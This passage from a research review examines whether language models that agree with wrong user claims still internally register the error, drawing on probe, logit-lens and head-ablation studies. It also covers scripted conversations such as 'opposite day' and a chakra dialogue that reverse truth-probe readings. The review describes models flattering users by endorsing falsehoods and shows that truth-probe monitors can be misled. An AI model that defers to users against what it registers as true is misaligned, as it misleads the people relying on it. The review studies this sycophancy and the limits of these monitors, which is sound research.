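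The overlap between the lists supports this only weakly, because it shows that the same heads respond most in both tasks, not how well they distinguish wrong answers from right ones. An experiment on two smaller models gives stronger support. Pandey trained Mistral 7B and Gemma-2-2B on 1,000 pairs of replies, where the preferred reply corrected a user who was wrong or agreed with one who was right. On new questions, agreement with wrong opinions fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral and from 52% to 28% in Gemma.

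Before and after this training, Pandey fitted a probe to separate wrong opinions from right ones, then applied it to plain statements. In Mistral, the probe scored a false statement higher than a true one about 84% of the time, before and after training. In Gemma, the figure went from 67% to 65%. Training on the same replies with the preferences shuffled made no difference either. The models had become much less sycophantic without getting better at representing which claims were false, so a lack of that information can't have been the main reason they agreed before.

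### Is the signal there when the model agrees?

If a model registers an error and agrees anyway, the error signal must be present when it agrees. Pandey's ranking averages over all wrong opinions, including the 72% that Gemma-2-2B rejected, so most of the signal could come from prompts where the model disagreed with the user.

Pandey's logit lens analysis separates prompts where the model agreed from prompts where it didn't. He subtracted the average reading on the first group from the average on the second. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral 7B, the difference peaked before the final layer and then shrank. He interprets this as the model detecting the error first and overriding it later. But the peak could come entirely from the prompts where the model disagreed. To show an override, the middle-layer readings would need to favour disagreement on the prompts where the model agreed, taken alone. In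 Llama 3.1 70B there was no such peak, and the difference was largest at the last layer.

Qwen3-8B provides better evidence because it agreed with every wrong opinion in the test set, so the signal can't have come from cases where it disagreed. A probe fitted to separate wrong opinions from right ones in this model also gave false statements higher scores than true ones 85% of the time. Information about the error therefore seems to have been present in the model even when it agreed.

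Qwen3-8B may have said yes because it tends to answer yes to anything in this format, rather than out of deference to the user. It also scored 50% on the true/false task, the score a model would get by calling every statement true. Such a tendency would be a clear case of report bias, but it would have little to do with sycophancy.

Pandey cites Qwen3-8B as another model whose accuracy survived the silencing of its shared heads, but it scored 50% both before and after. That is chance, so it had no above-chance accuracy to lose. Silencing the heads also lowered its agreement by 61 points, whereas it raised Gemma-2-2B's by 53. Without Qwen3-8B, the evidence that accuracy survives comes from Gemma-2-2B and from Qwen2.5-32B, whose accuracy went from 68.5% to 67.5%.

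Even in those two models, the stable accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems. The true/false prompts contained no user opinion, so a model whose belief changes under a user's influence would also pass this test. The stable accuracy shows only that silencing the heads didn't damage what the model had learned in training.

The 81% figure also covers only wrong opinions. If silencing the heads made Gemma agree more often with correct opinions too, part of the increase would come from a shift in its response criterion. Comparing its rate of agreement with correct opinions before and after silencing would show whether this happened.

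According to Pandey, earlier work by Ying and colleagues found a weaker signal. Their truth probes did little better than chance on sycophancy in chat models, scoring 59% to 62% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. Pandey attributes the gap between these scores and his own higher ones to the type of probe. He argues that probes fitted to the full activations pick up features specific to one task, while a simple difference between averages captures what the tasks share. However, his appendix describes the probe behind his own scores as a logistic regression on the full activations, which by his argument should have failed. The direction of transfer may matter more, since Ying and colleagues applied truth probes to sycophancy and Pandey did the reverse.

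Even if the signal is real and present whenever the model agrees, it wouldn't show that the model has kept the right answer. A model can register that Sydney isn't the capital of Australia without being able to retrieve Canberra, just as people can reject a can of Sunkist without recalling the Coke. The signal would establish report bias but not rule out memory impairment, and an operator who wanted to replace the wrong answer would need more than the signal. Pandey's prompts asked only for a yes or no. Asking the same model to choose between Canberra and a city nobody had mentioned, with the opinion still in the context, would test whether it can still find the answer.

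It is also unclear how far these findings extend to current models. The twelve models are well behind the frontier, and the results change with size even among them. In both 70-billion-parameter Llamas, replacing the outputs of the shared heads had no more effect than replacing those of random heads. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, with other components taking over, and the effect of removing the direction supports this explanation. Even so, the finding about Gemma's 13 heads doesn't carry over to these larger models in the same form.

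### An opinion that arrives before the answer

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, avoided the problem of mixed trials by using only science questions that a model answered correctly by itself but got wrong after the user endorsed a particular wrong option. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and described Llama in the most detail.

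The logit lens showed all four options close to 25% until layer 16, with or without a user opinion in the prompt. After that, the correct option rose when there was no opinion, and the user's option rose when there was one. The correct option was never ahead at one layer and then behind at a later one.

To find the layer at which the opinion took effect, Chen and colleagues replaced the activations at the end of the prompt, one layer at a time, with those from the run without the opinion. If the replacement restores the right answer at some layer, the cause of the error had already reached the end of the prompt by that layer. For comparison, they ran prompts with no opinion in which two options had swapped letters, so the model's answer changed for a legitimate reason. Replacing activations in those prompts made a difference only from layer 17, where the model selects its answer. With an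 opinion in the prompt, it began to make a difference around layer 12. The opinion therefore takes effect several layers before the model selects an answer, and influences the selection.

A group of early attention heads carries the user's opinion. Probes could read the user's answer from the output of these heads, but not the correct answer. Silencing a few of them removed most of the sycophancy in Llama and reduced accuracy only slightly on questions where the user gave no opinion. In the other two models, the opinion was spread over more heads.

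The heads do more than copy a letter. Each of three changes to the setup left eight of the ten most influential heads the same: having the model answer in its own words, having the user give the opinion in a second turn, and having the user only describe the answer, calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element".

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) gives a compatible account of the later layers. The heads that determine the final choice mostly copy whichever option they attend to, and persuasion works largely by redirecting their attention. Replacing the attention pattern in a persuaded run with one from a run without persuasion, while leaving the content available to the heads unchanged, counteracted the persuasion. But the replacement pattern came from a run where the model was choosing correctly, so it already contained the choice, and the result doesn't show that the persuaded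 model still preferred the right option.

Chen and colleagues think Pandey's heads "likely reflect truthfulness rather than opinion", because he found them by comparing prompts that contain a wrong opinion with prompts that contain a right one. The two sets do seem to have different functions, since silencing Pandey's heads in Gemma-2-2B made the model agree more, while silencing Chen's made models agree less. One set could register that the claim is false while the other carries the claim itself.

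The studies give conflicting accounts of how the model comes to agree with a false claim. In Pandey's account, the model detects the error and something later overrides that signal. In the account by Chen and colleagues, the user's opinion takes effect so early that the model never selects the correct answer. The prompts may explain some of this difference. When the prompt is "Am I correct?", detecting an error is part of the task, whereas the model can answer a multiple-choice question without evaluating the user's claim. The logit lens would also miss an error signal that the model hadn't turned into a preference for one of the options. Running Pandey's probe on the prompts used by Chen and colleagues, where the model agrees with the user every time, would show whether it detects the error there too.

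### Doubt and matters of taste

Users can also get a model to abandon its answer without proposing another. Chen and colleagues had a user reply to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same as when the user proposed an answer. Several of the other six carried the correct answer just before the model gave it up, and the researchers infer that these heads suppress it.

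The model had stated the right answer one turn earlier, and that answer was still in the conversation. The heads may therefore have been tracking what the model said before rather than what is true, even though the model appears to have the right answer and give a different one. Starting from a wrong first answer would separate these two possibilities, because the heads would then carry either the earlier answer or the correct one.

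Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, distinguished sycophancy about facts from sycophancy about opinions. In their conversations, the user insisted either on a false claim that the assistant had corrected or on an opinion about which it had stayed neutral. They fitted probes to detect whether the assistant gave in or held firm. In Gemma 3 12B, a probe fitted to factual cases also worked on opinions, ranking a reply in which the assistant gave in above one in which it held firm 91% of the time. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 61%. The directions for the two kinds of sycophancy were closely aligned in Gemma (a cosine of 0.84, where 1 means identical) and almost unrelated in Llama (−0.11).

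Pandey had compared the same two kinds of agreement in five models and found nearly unrelated directions in all of them, although both kinds involved many of the same heads. Gemma 3 12B wasn't among the five, which may explain why the results differ. Pandey also recorded activations before the model replied, and his factual direction separates wrong claims from right ones. Baez and colleagues recorded them at the end of the reply, after the model had given in or held firm, so their direction may partly reflect the wording of a concession. That wording could be much the same for facts and matters of taste, whether or not the model still represented the user's factual claim as false.

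## Conversations that reverse what a truth probe reads

The models Pandey studied seemed to register a user's error even when they agreed with it. Lampinen and colleagues, by contrast, found that after a long scripted conversation, a truth probe scored Gemma 3 27B's wrong answers as true.

### Scoring both answers to each question

Lampinen and colleagues used sets of yes/no questions in which "yes" was correct for half the questions. They added a question to the end of the conversation, supplied "yes" in one run and "no" in another as if the model had answered, and recorded the activations at each answer. A truth probe fitted to questions about general facts then scored each answer.

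The margin score adds up the differences between the two:

M = Σ [s(factual answer) − s(non-factual answer)]

Here s is the probe's score, and the sum runs over all the questions in a set. M is positive when the probe favours the true answers overall and negative when it favours the false ones.

Suppose a set has only two questions, with these invented scores:

| Question | Correct answer | "Yes" and "no" before | Margin before | "Yes" and "no" after | Margin after |
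|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a blocked chakra cause an illness? | No | −1 and 2 | 3 | 1 and −2 | −3 |
| Do chakras lack medical evidence? | Yes | 3 and −2 | 5 | −1 and 1 | −2 |
| Total | | | 8 | | −5 |

Balancing the two kinds of question matters because a conversation might only make the model more likely to say yes. If that added four points to every "yes", the first margin would fall by four, the second would rise by four, and the total would still be 8. A drop in the scores of all answers would cancel out too. Lampinen and colleagues saw a general drop after one conversation, but the false answers still scored higher than the true ones.

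A single large reversal can outweigh several small positive margins, so a negative total doesn't mean that every question reversed.

### Opposite day

A truth probe fitted to ordinary questions may have learned to detect the answer the model is expected to give rather than the true answer, because in ordinary conversations the two are the same.

Lampinen and colleagues tested this with a scripted game. The user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer, and the assistant soon asserts that the Earth is about a million times larger than the Sun. After this script, Gemma answered only 11.8% of general questions correctly. To get so many wrong on request, the model must still have had access to the right answers, so this is a very clear case of report bias. Yet after a few turns, the ordinary probe's readings reversed as well. Anyone monitoring Gemma with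 this probe would have concluded that it had come to represent the Earth as larger than the Sun.

They therefore added examples from opposite day to the probe's training data, labelled by what is actually true. A simplified version of the probe shows why this helps. Let f be +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and let e be +1 for the answer the context calls for and −1 for the other. The probe's score is

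s = a·f + b·e

In an ordinary context f and e are equal, so the probe separates true from false whenever a + b is positive, even if a is zero and the probe ignores truth. On opposite day e is the reverse of f, so the probe succeeds only if a − b is positive. It therefore succeeds in both contexts only if a is greater than |b|. Such a probe will still score the true answer higher if a later conversation changes only the answer the context calls for. A negative margin would mean either that the model's representation of truth had reversed, or that the probe was reading another feature that correlated with truth in both training contexts.

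*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar step by comparing two probes. One was trained on true and false statements, and the other also saw questions where the instructions demanded the wrong answer. The paper then tested both on sums where the wrong answer followed a formatting instruction and the right answer broke it. In Gemma 3 27B, the first probe ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 3.5% of the time, and the second did so 98.8% of the time. Without such a control, a truth probe can mostly detect whether an answer follows instructions, rather than whether it is true.

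### The replayed conversations

The conversation about consciousness is adapted from a real one between Murray Shanahan and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) analyses two long exchanges they had in March 2024, including this one. Shanahan began by asking Claude to whisper a story about its situation, then asked about Claude's consciousness. Lampinen and colleagues changed the names so that the script referred to Gemma. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 write the conversation about chakras.

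The table shows how often Gemma answered correctly after each script.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

The model got none of the yes/no questions about chakras right, which means it reliably picked the false answer. If it had only been confused, it would have got about half right. The margin score also became negative on the topic of each conversation but stayed positive on general facts. These conversations mainly affected their own subject, whereas opposite day had reversed nearly everything. The chakra script also reduced Gemma's accuracy on questions about its identity by more than a quarter.

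The readings reversed whether or not the probe's training had included opposite day, and across the layers where the probe reliably separated true answers from false ones. Simple obedience is a poor explanation for the reversal, because training on opposite day had corrected the probe for it.

The chakra questions are a cleaner test than the questions about whether the model is conscious. Model consciousness is unsettled, unlike the size of the Earth, and Shanahan and Singler point out that developers have trained some models to deny it firmly. A reversal on that topic could mean that the model had dropped a trained disclaimer without changing what it represented about the world.

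### What made the reversal stronger or weaker

Lampinen and colleagues also let the model write its own side of a conversation, because replaying another model's words might have had an artificial effect. The readings reversed in much the same way.

In another script, two language models argued over whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the probe's readings swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was arguing.

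Fiction changed the probe's readings much less. Lampinen and colleagues wrote conversations in which a user asks for a science-fiction story and the assistant provides one. A story about a civilisation inside the Sun hardly changed the readings. A story about a conscious language model that shared Gemma's name changed them somewhat more, but far less than the conversation about consciousness had.

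Lampinen and colleagues also added a turn to the end of the chakra conversation, in which the user says that it was an evaluation and asks the assistant to review its answers. The scripted assistant then criticises them. This is much like warning a witness that the narrative was wrong. The readings on chakras moved a long way back towards the true answers, but the margin did not become clearly positive again. Unexpectedly, the margin on general facts also shrank, although the model still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the self-criticism may have made the model less confident in general.

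The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change, possibly because smaller models follow long contexts less well. Outside the Gemma family, Alibaba's Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day reversal. The consciousness questions were not a useful test for this model because it answered only 52.2% of them correctly to begin with, which is about chance.

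### The case for a changed belief

The evidence that would normally identify a belief suggested that Gemma's had changed. It gave false answers to a set of related questions, and a probe trained to ignore obedience scored those answers as true. But on opposite day, the same kind of probe could identify the truth even though the answers were false.

The weak effect of fiction also fits this interpretation. People have more reason to believe a claim they hear in an apparently serious conversation than one they read in a novel. If Gemma treated the conversation as evidence about chakras but didn't treat the story as evidence about the Sun, we would expect the conversation to change the probe's readings more, as it did.

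As a further contrast, Von Klinski and colleagues openly assigned models roles such as "a staunch flat-earther" and collected their false answers in character. They used 15 characters and only questions that the model answered correctly as an ordinary assistant. In Gemma 3 27B, the probe trained with forced wrong answers ranked true answers above false ones 94.5% of the time. Only the false answers followed a role instruction, so the probe might have been reacting to the instruction. When the researchers put both kinds of answer after the same instruction, the figure was still 90.0%. It was 99.9% for an astrologer and 84.3% for a life coach who teaches "quantum manifestation", the two characters closest to the chakra script. The lowest figure was 69.3%, for a wizard from the world of Harry Potter.

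*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) likewise found that prompting models to play historical figures changed what they said but had little effect on truth-probe readings.

So a model can play a character with false beliefs while its activations still distinguish true statements from false ones. If the chakra conversation had only led Gemma to play such a character, the true answers should still have scored higher. The comparison isn't exact, because von Klinski and colleagues used a different probe and single-turn conversations. But they used the same model, so the difference is harder to dismiss as a quirk of Gemma.

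Geng and colleagues found that accumulated context changed which tools models chose as well as what they stated, but they did not examine the models' activations.

### The case for a role

Lampinen and colleagues instead think the activations change to fit whatever role the conversation has given the model, and that calling this a change of belief makes the model sound too much like a person.

Their explanation draws on *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023). A language model learns to continue text. In a conversation, the assistant is a character in that text, and the model produces lines that fit what the character has said so far. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to improvisation because the model narrows down a range of possible characters as the conversation goes on, without ever settling on one. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey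 and Olah, 2026) takes the related view that the later stages of training select and refine one of these characters, the helpful assistant.

The two-sided argument is the best evidence for this explanation. A belief based on the arguments should depend on everything said so far, and each new turn should change it less as the arguments accumulate. Gemma's readings instead swung with each change of speaker. But a belief that overweighted the latest argument would also swing, because each speaker's turn ends with arguments for that speaker's side. To separate these two explanations, researchers could keep the transcript the same and change only which speaker gives the next answer. If the readings still reversed, the role would have to be the cause.

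Lampinen and colleagues also cite the similar results from replayed and self-produced conversations, since a model that is only given a script has not persuaded itself of anything. This evidence is weaker because the text in the context makes the same claims whoever wrote it, so a belief based on that text would also change in both cases.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that conversations of this kind shift a model's character. The researchers had three models play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and recorded their average activations in each. Subtracting the average over all the roles from the average for the ordinary assistant gave a direction that measures how assistant-like a model is at any moment. Coding and writing tasks kept the models near the assistant end. Conversations about AI self-awareness moved them well away from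 it, and pushing the activations even further often produced mystical, theatrical speech. This speech closely resembles that of an assistant that ends a talk about chakras by calling itself a god.

Lu and colleagues also found that a model's position along this direction depended mostly on the latest user message, whose content alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position. It explained only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A role that depends so heavily on the latest message could easily swing from turn to turn, as in the argument. But the direction measures character rather than truth, and Gemma 3 was not among the three models, so these results make the role explanation more plausible without testing it.

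### A belief about who is speaking

The two explanations may be closer than they look. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a conversation as evidence about which of several hidden concepts is at work, and a concept can be a character. If c is one character, c′ stands for the alternatives and x is the context, Bayes' rule gives

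P(c | x) / P(c′ | x) = [P(c) / P(c′)] × [P(x | c) / P(x | c′)]

Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that its character is a mystic, and every turn of the script is three times as likely from a mystic as from an ordinary assistant. The odds start at 1 to 99 and triple with each turn. The probability is only 45% after four turns, but it reaches 71% after five and 88% after six. Small, steady evidence can therefore produce a sudden change in answers.

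Bigelow and colleagues tested this account mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They showed it up to 128 examples of answers that fitted a personality, such as a psychopath's or a moral nihilist's, and measured how likely it was to answer the same way. That likelihood changed slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Each further example counted for less than it does in the simple calculation above. Once they allowed for this, the account's predictions for new cases correlated at 0.98 with the measured probabilities.

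On this account, the model updates its belief about who is speaking, not its belief about chakras. It may treat the mystic as the likely speaker and give a mystic's answers, while retaining the information that a doctor would answer differently. But Bigelow and colleagues predicted the model's answers and did not check whether its activations still contained that information.

The opposite-day control doesn't settle this either. Someone playing the game still thinks the Sun is larger than the Earth, so in both of the probe's training contexts the true answer is also the one the character believes. The probe could therefore have learned to detect the character's beliefs. In one test, von Klinski and colleagues described a character called Nora who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and told the model that its answer need not agree with her. In Gemma 3 27B, a probe trained without forced wrong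 answers ranked Nora's answer above the right one every time, but the probe trained with them ranked the right answer higher 99.9% of the time. So this kind of training can stop a probe from following a character's beliefs, at least for simple arithmetic and a character introduced in one sentence.

The role explanation has another problem. If a model is always playing a role, the correct answers it gave before the conversation came from a role too. Shanahan and colleagues accept this, writing that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice" of the underlying model. Calling the later answers a role then does little to distinguish them from the earlier ones. Unlike an actor who plays a mystic but still has their own opinions about chakras, a model whose activations all represent the mystic's claims as true has no separate opinion, at least until the context changes. Its state therefore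 counts as a belief change.

It would be more useful to know whether the activations still encode the truth anywhere while the role lasts, and the probe from von Klinski and colleagues could help show this. They built it to recover what the ordinary assistant would say, have already fitted it to Gemma 3 27B, and name long conversations as future work. If the probe still ranked the true answers higher after the chakra script, Gemma would be closer to an actor, and its false answers closer to report bias. If its ranking also reversed, the case for a changed belief would be stronger.

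### Readings taken after the answer

The study's design limits what we can conclude from these reversals. Lampinen and colleagues could test only a few conversations because each one needed its own set of questions. Asking the question may also have changed the role the model was playing, since a direct question about chakras invites the character to defend itself.

A more serious limit is that the probe scored activations at an answer the researchers had already supplied, so those activations can't have caused the choice of that answer. They may reflect how the model processed the supplied "yes" or "no", including how well it fitted with what the assistant had said earlier. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) also found, in four smaller models, that added context can change the angle and length of a truth direction, so a probe fitted in other contexts may no longer align with it.

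Lampinen and colleagues did try a causal intervention, but with a different direction. They fitted this direction to activations just before the answer, where it predicted whether the correct answer was yes. Adding it to the activations in an empty context made Gemma more likely to say yes, but adding it after the chakra conversation made Gemma more likely to say no. For the questions about consciousness, the effect was similar with and without the conversation.

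An operator who tested such an intervention on short prompts could therefore make the model's answers worse in a long conversation. But the experiment doesn't show that the reversed readings in the main study influenced the false answers, because it used different activations at a different point in the text.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) provides some causal evidence from a simpler setting, in which Llama 3 8B read false sentences before completing a sentence about which language someone speaks. When the researchers intervened on the part of the activations that separates true sentences from false ones, the correct answer tended to become more likely. In that model, activations related to truth therefore helped to carry the influence of a misleading context. A comparable test on Gemma would be to intervene before it answers a question about chakras, with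 the whole conversation still in place, and check whether the correct answers return.

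## Whether the belief moved or the probe stopped working

Researchers usually fit truth probes to short statements without any preceding text. If such a probe scores "chakras can cause illness" as false when the statement appears alone but as true after a long conversation, there are three possible explanations.

The statement's representation may have moved along a stable truth direction, from the false side to the true side, as we would expect if the model's belief had changed. Or the context may have rotated the direction, so that the model still separates true statements from false ones, but along a different direction from the one the probe measures. Or the probe may never have tracked truth, and the conversation may have changed something that went with truth in the probe's training data, such as how likely a sentence is, how well it coheres with the surrounding text, or whether it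 is the expected answer.

### How a rotation can look like a reversal

Suppose a model's activations have only two dimensions. Without context, a true statement sits at (½, 0) and a false one at (−½, 0). The difference between them, the true/false contrast, is (1, 0). A probe that reads only the first dimension scores the true statement higher by a margin of 1. If a context rotates the contrast by an angle θ without changing its length, the contrast becomes (cos θ, sin θ). The probe still reads only the first dimension, so its margin becomes cos θ.

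| Rotation | New contrast | Old probe's margin | Refitted probe's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 60° | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 1 |
| 90° | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| 120° | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 |
| 180° | (−1, 0) | −1 | 1 |

The old probe's margin halves at 60°, and at 120° the probe scores false statements above true ones, although a probe refitted in the new context would still separate them perfectly.

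Context can also change the length of the contrast. If the new contrast is r times as long as the old one, the old probe's margin is multiplied by r cos θ. Doubling the length while rotating the contrast by 60° gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, which leaves the margin the same, so an unchanged reading doesn't prove that the contrast is unchanged.

The last row of the table shows a problem with refitting. A rotation of 180° swaps true and false statements along the original direction, which is what a complete change of belief would look like. Yet a probe refitted with labels for what is actually true would still classify them all correctly, because it would learn to reverse the reading. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, describe a forecaster who predicts share prices well by saying the opposite of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate, but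 they aren't what the uncle thinks.

Researchers can avoid this by refitting the probe on unrelated facts in the same context, then applying it to the disputed statements. If the whole direction has rotated, the refitted probe will score the true answers higher again. If only the disputed statements have moved, the refitted probe will agree with the old one. In the replayed conversations, the old probe still favoured true answers on general facts but reversed on chakras, so a rotation past 90° across all subjects can't explain the reversal, though a rotation confined to chakras still could.

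### Measuring the rotation

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured changes in both angle and length. They used four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo 12B, Qwen3 4B and SmolLM3 3B. For each statement, they wrote prompts telling the model to support it or to refute it, with and without a relevant context. Supporting a true statement or refuting a false one counted as a true completion, and the reverse counted as a false one. They recorded the activations just before the model began its completion, and defined the statement's truth vector v as the activations for the true completion minus those for the false one. With v_c for the vector with context and v_n for the vector without it, the angle and relative magnitude are

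θ = arccos[(v_c · v_n) / (‖v_c‖ ‖v_n‖)] and R = ‖v_c‖² / ‖v_n‖²

They describe R as a ratio of distances, but the formula squares the lengths. If they computed R as written, an R of 1.2 means the true and false completions are only about 10% further apart.

In all four models, the two vectors were almost at right angles in the early layers and then became much more similar. The angle was smallest around layer 15 in Llama and Mistral and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller models, but it never reached zero. After that it usually levelled off.

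Contexts that contradicted what the models had learned in training produced larger angles than contexts that agreed with it, and in every model except SmolLM3 the angle rose again in the later layers. In Llama's final layer, contradictory contexts rotated the vector 18 to 22 degrees further than random text of the same length did. Contexts that agreed with the model rotated it between about 2 degrees further and 8 degrees less than random text did. The effect of contradiction was much weaker in SmolLM3, at 2 to 5 degrees. Changes in the vector's length were less consistent. With contradictory contexts, R was 1.20 in Llama and 1.26 in SmolLM3, but 0.98 in the other two models.

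However, these vectors may have little to do with truth, because the prompts told the model which side to take. For a true statement, v is the activations for supporting it minus those for refuting it. For a false statement, v is the same difference with its sign reversed. The sign is the same with and without context, so it cancels out of both formulas, and shuffling the truth labels would leave every θ and R unchanged. θ and R therefore measure how context changes the difference between arguing for a claim and arguing against it. Adarsh and colleagues also found that pushing activations along these vectors reliably flipped the models' output, but a direction that represented only the assigned side would also flip it.

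Averaging the angles of single statements can also exaggerate the rotation. Suppose each vector has a part that is the same for all statements and contexts, plus an equally long part specific to the statement and context. If these parts are all at right angles to one another, the cosine between a statement's vectors in two contexts is 1/(√2 × √2) = ½. Every statement appears to rotate by 60°, although the shared direction hasn't moved. Researchers fit a probe to many statements at once, so it mostly picks up the shared part.

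Other evidence suggests that the truth direction is fairly stable. According to Adarsh and colleagues, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions in more capable models. It also found that probes trained on factual statements worked on summaries and on questions about a supplied passage. But a probe can still rank every true statement above its false counterpart after the direction rotates by 60° or even 80°, so successful transfer doesn't rule out a large rotation.

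### Sentences that should matter and sentences that shouldn't

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured how a probe's score for a sentence depends on the sentences before it. Their prompts did not tell the model what to argue. They tested Llama 2 at two sizes and OLMo 7B with and without instruction training, all far behind current models. In one set of prompts, the premises were that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is winter there. The last sentence answered the question of when New York has its shortest days.

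In Llama 2 7B, a probe trained without premises assigned an average probability of 78% to answers that the premises supported and 24% to answers that they contradicted. The supported answers were also the correct ones, so these averages might have reflected what the model learned in training. But when the same premises were described as incorrect, the averages moved to 59% and 41%. The probe's output therefore depended on the context, even though the probe was trained without any.

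The probe also responded to text that should have made no difference. Random characters in place of the premises changed its scores about as much, on average, as the real premises did, and unrelated premises had 90% of the effect. Training the probe with premises present cut both figures to a little over half. Without a control that uses irrelevant text, a researcher could mistake general sensitivity to added text for a response to evidence.

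The probes were also poor at registering denials in another set of prompts, which described a picture the model couldn't see. A probe trained on examples that included such descriptions gave sentences that followed from the description an average score of 90%, and still gave them 81% when the text called the description incorrect. So it could rate "The children are wet" as probably true even after the text said that the description "Four children are playing in some water" was incorrect. The readings here seem to have depended more on what the text mentioned than on what it asserted.

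The instruction-trained version of OLMo 7B treated earlier assertions as true more often in its later layers. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction training makes a model more likely to represent such assertions as true even when they conflict with its own evaluation.

They also tested whether the truth direction is used in inference. In Llama 2 13B, they moved the activations at the end of each premise towards "false" without changing the words. Conclusions that the premise supported became less probable, by up to about ten percentage points, and conclusions that it contradicted became more probable. The model therefore seems to use what the direction encodes in inferring what follows from a premise. But the effect is modest, and the researchers measured it with the same direction they had changed, so it doesn't show that the model would have given different answers.

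### What the probe may have tracked instead

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, argue that probes for correctness track which answer is more probable under the model. To separate this from correctness, they trained some probes on pairs of answers where the correct one was more probable, and others on pairs where a wrong one was. They labelled correct answers the same way in both cases. On new questions, the first group of probes chose correct answers more often than a baseline that used the probability of each answer's wording, and the second group chose them less often. Both results held in all twelve combinations of model and question set.

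They also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, with the answer to which the model assigned a higher probability as the positive example. In Gemma 3 12B, these probes identified the correct answer to 83% of new science questions, compared with 65% for the baseline.

If a probe tracks the model's preferred answer, a reversed reading gives no evidence of belief change beyond the reversed answer itself. Anything that made the model favour the false answer, including deference to the user, would reverse the reading too. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe to a model's first answers, froze it, and followed its readings after the user spoke again. In Qwen2.5-7B, the readings moved with the answer the model kept, which is consistent with the probe tracking the preferred answer.

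This can't be true of every probe. Von Klinski and colleagues trained probes with forced wrong answers, and those probes ranked the truth higher while the model was giving false answers in character. Yu and colleagues also didn't test long misleading conversations, but their results are still a good reason to distrust probes trained only on questions where the model's preferred answer was correct.

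Another possibility is that the probe tracks coherence with the surrounding text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* shows how coherence could get mixed up with truth. In a very small model, a truth direction formed because true statements in the training text tended to appear alongside other true ones, so distinguishing true from false helped the model predict what came next. Such a direction might respond to a run of false statements because they change the model's predictions about the text, whether or not the model believes them.

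Even a sentence's grammar can interfere with a probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared a direction that gives opposite readings for affirmative and negated sentences with one that works for both. At layer 7, the first accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the second for about 10%. By the middle layers, the second accounted for more of it than the first.

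The problem can persist in late layers if the training data contain too few negations. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on the last layer of Meta's 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The probes classified 82.6% of scientific statements correctly but only 40.8% of their negations, which is worse than guessing. When they added the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negations rose only to 52.6%.

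### Moving the boundary without changing the context

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on statements about cities, medical treatments and word meanings. They added statements about fictional things, such as the underwater city of Bikini Bottom, and about things they invented, such as a city called Norminsk. They counted both kinds of added statement as neither true nor false.

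In one test, they retrained a probe with some of the added statements labelled true, then counted how many real truths it no longer classified as true. The median across models was below 2% for cities, 4% for treatments and 8% for words. In the other test, they put 100 of the added statements into the prompt and asked the model whether each real truth was true, false or neither. With made-up statements, the median model withdrew 49% to 67% of its earlier "true" answers about cities and words. With familiar fiction, it withdrew 17% to 34%.

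These results don't show that the models' representations of truth stayed stable while their answers changed. The retrained probe used activations from statements without the added context, so the first test measures how much the boundary depends on what researchers label true. Running the original probe with the 100 statements in the prompt would measure how much the boundary depends on what the model has just read.

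A follow-up, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, comes closer. They had 12 models process sentences of the form "Given x, P", where P is a claim that a probe classifies as believed and x is another claim that it doesn't classify as disbelieved. The stability of P is the share of these other claims that leave its probability above a threshold t:

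γ(P) = (number of x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of x)

A model may give "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" the same probability when each is assessed alone. If it also rates "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, the claim that Oslo is in Norway is likely to be less stable than the claim about Paris.

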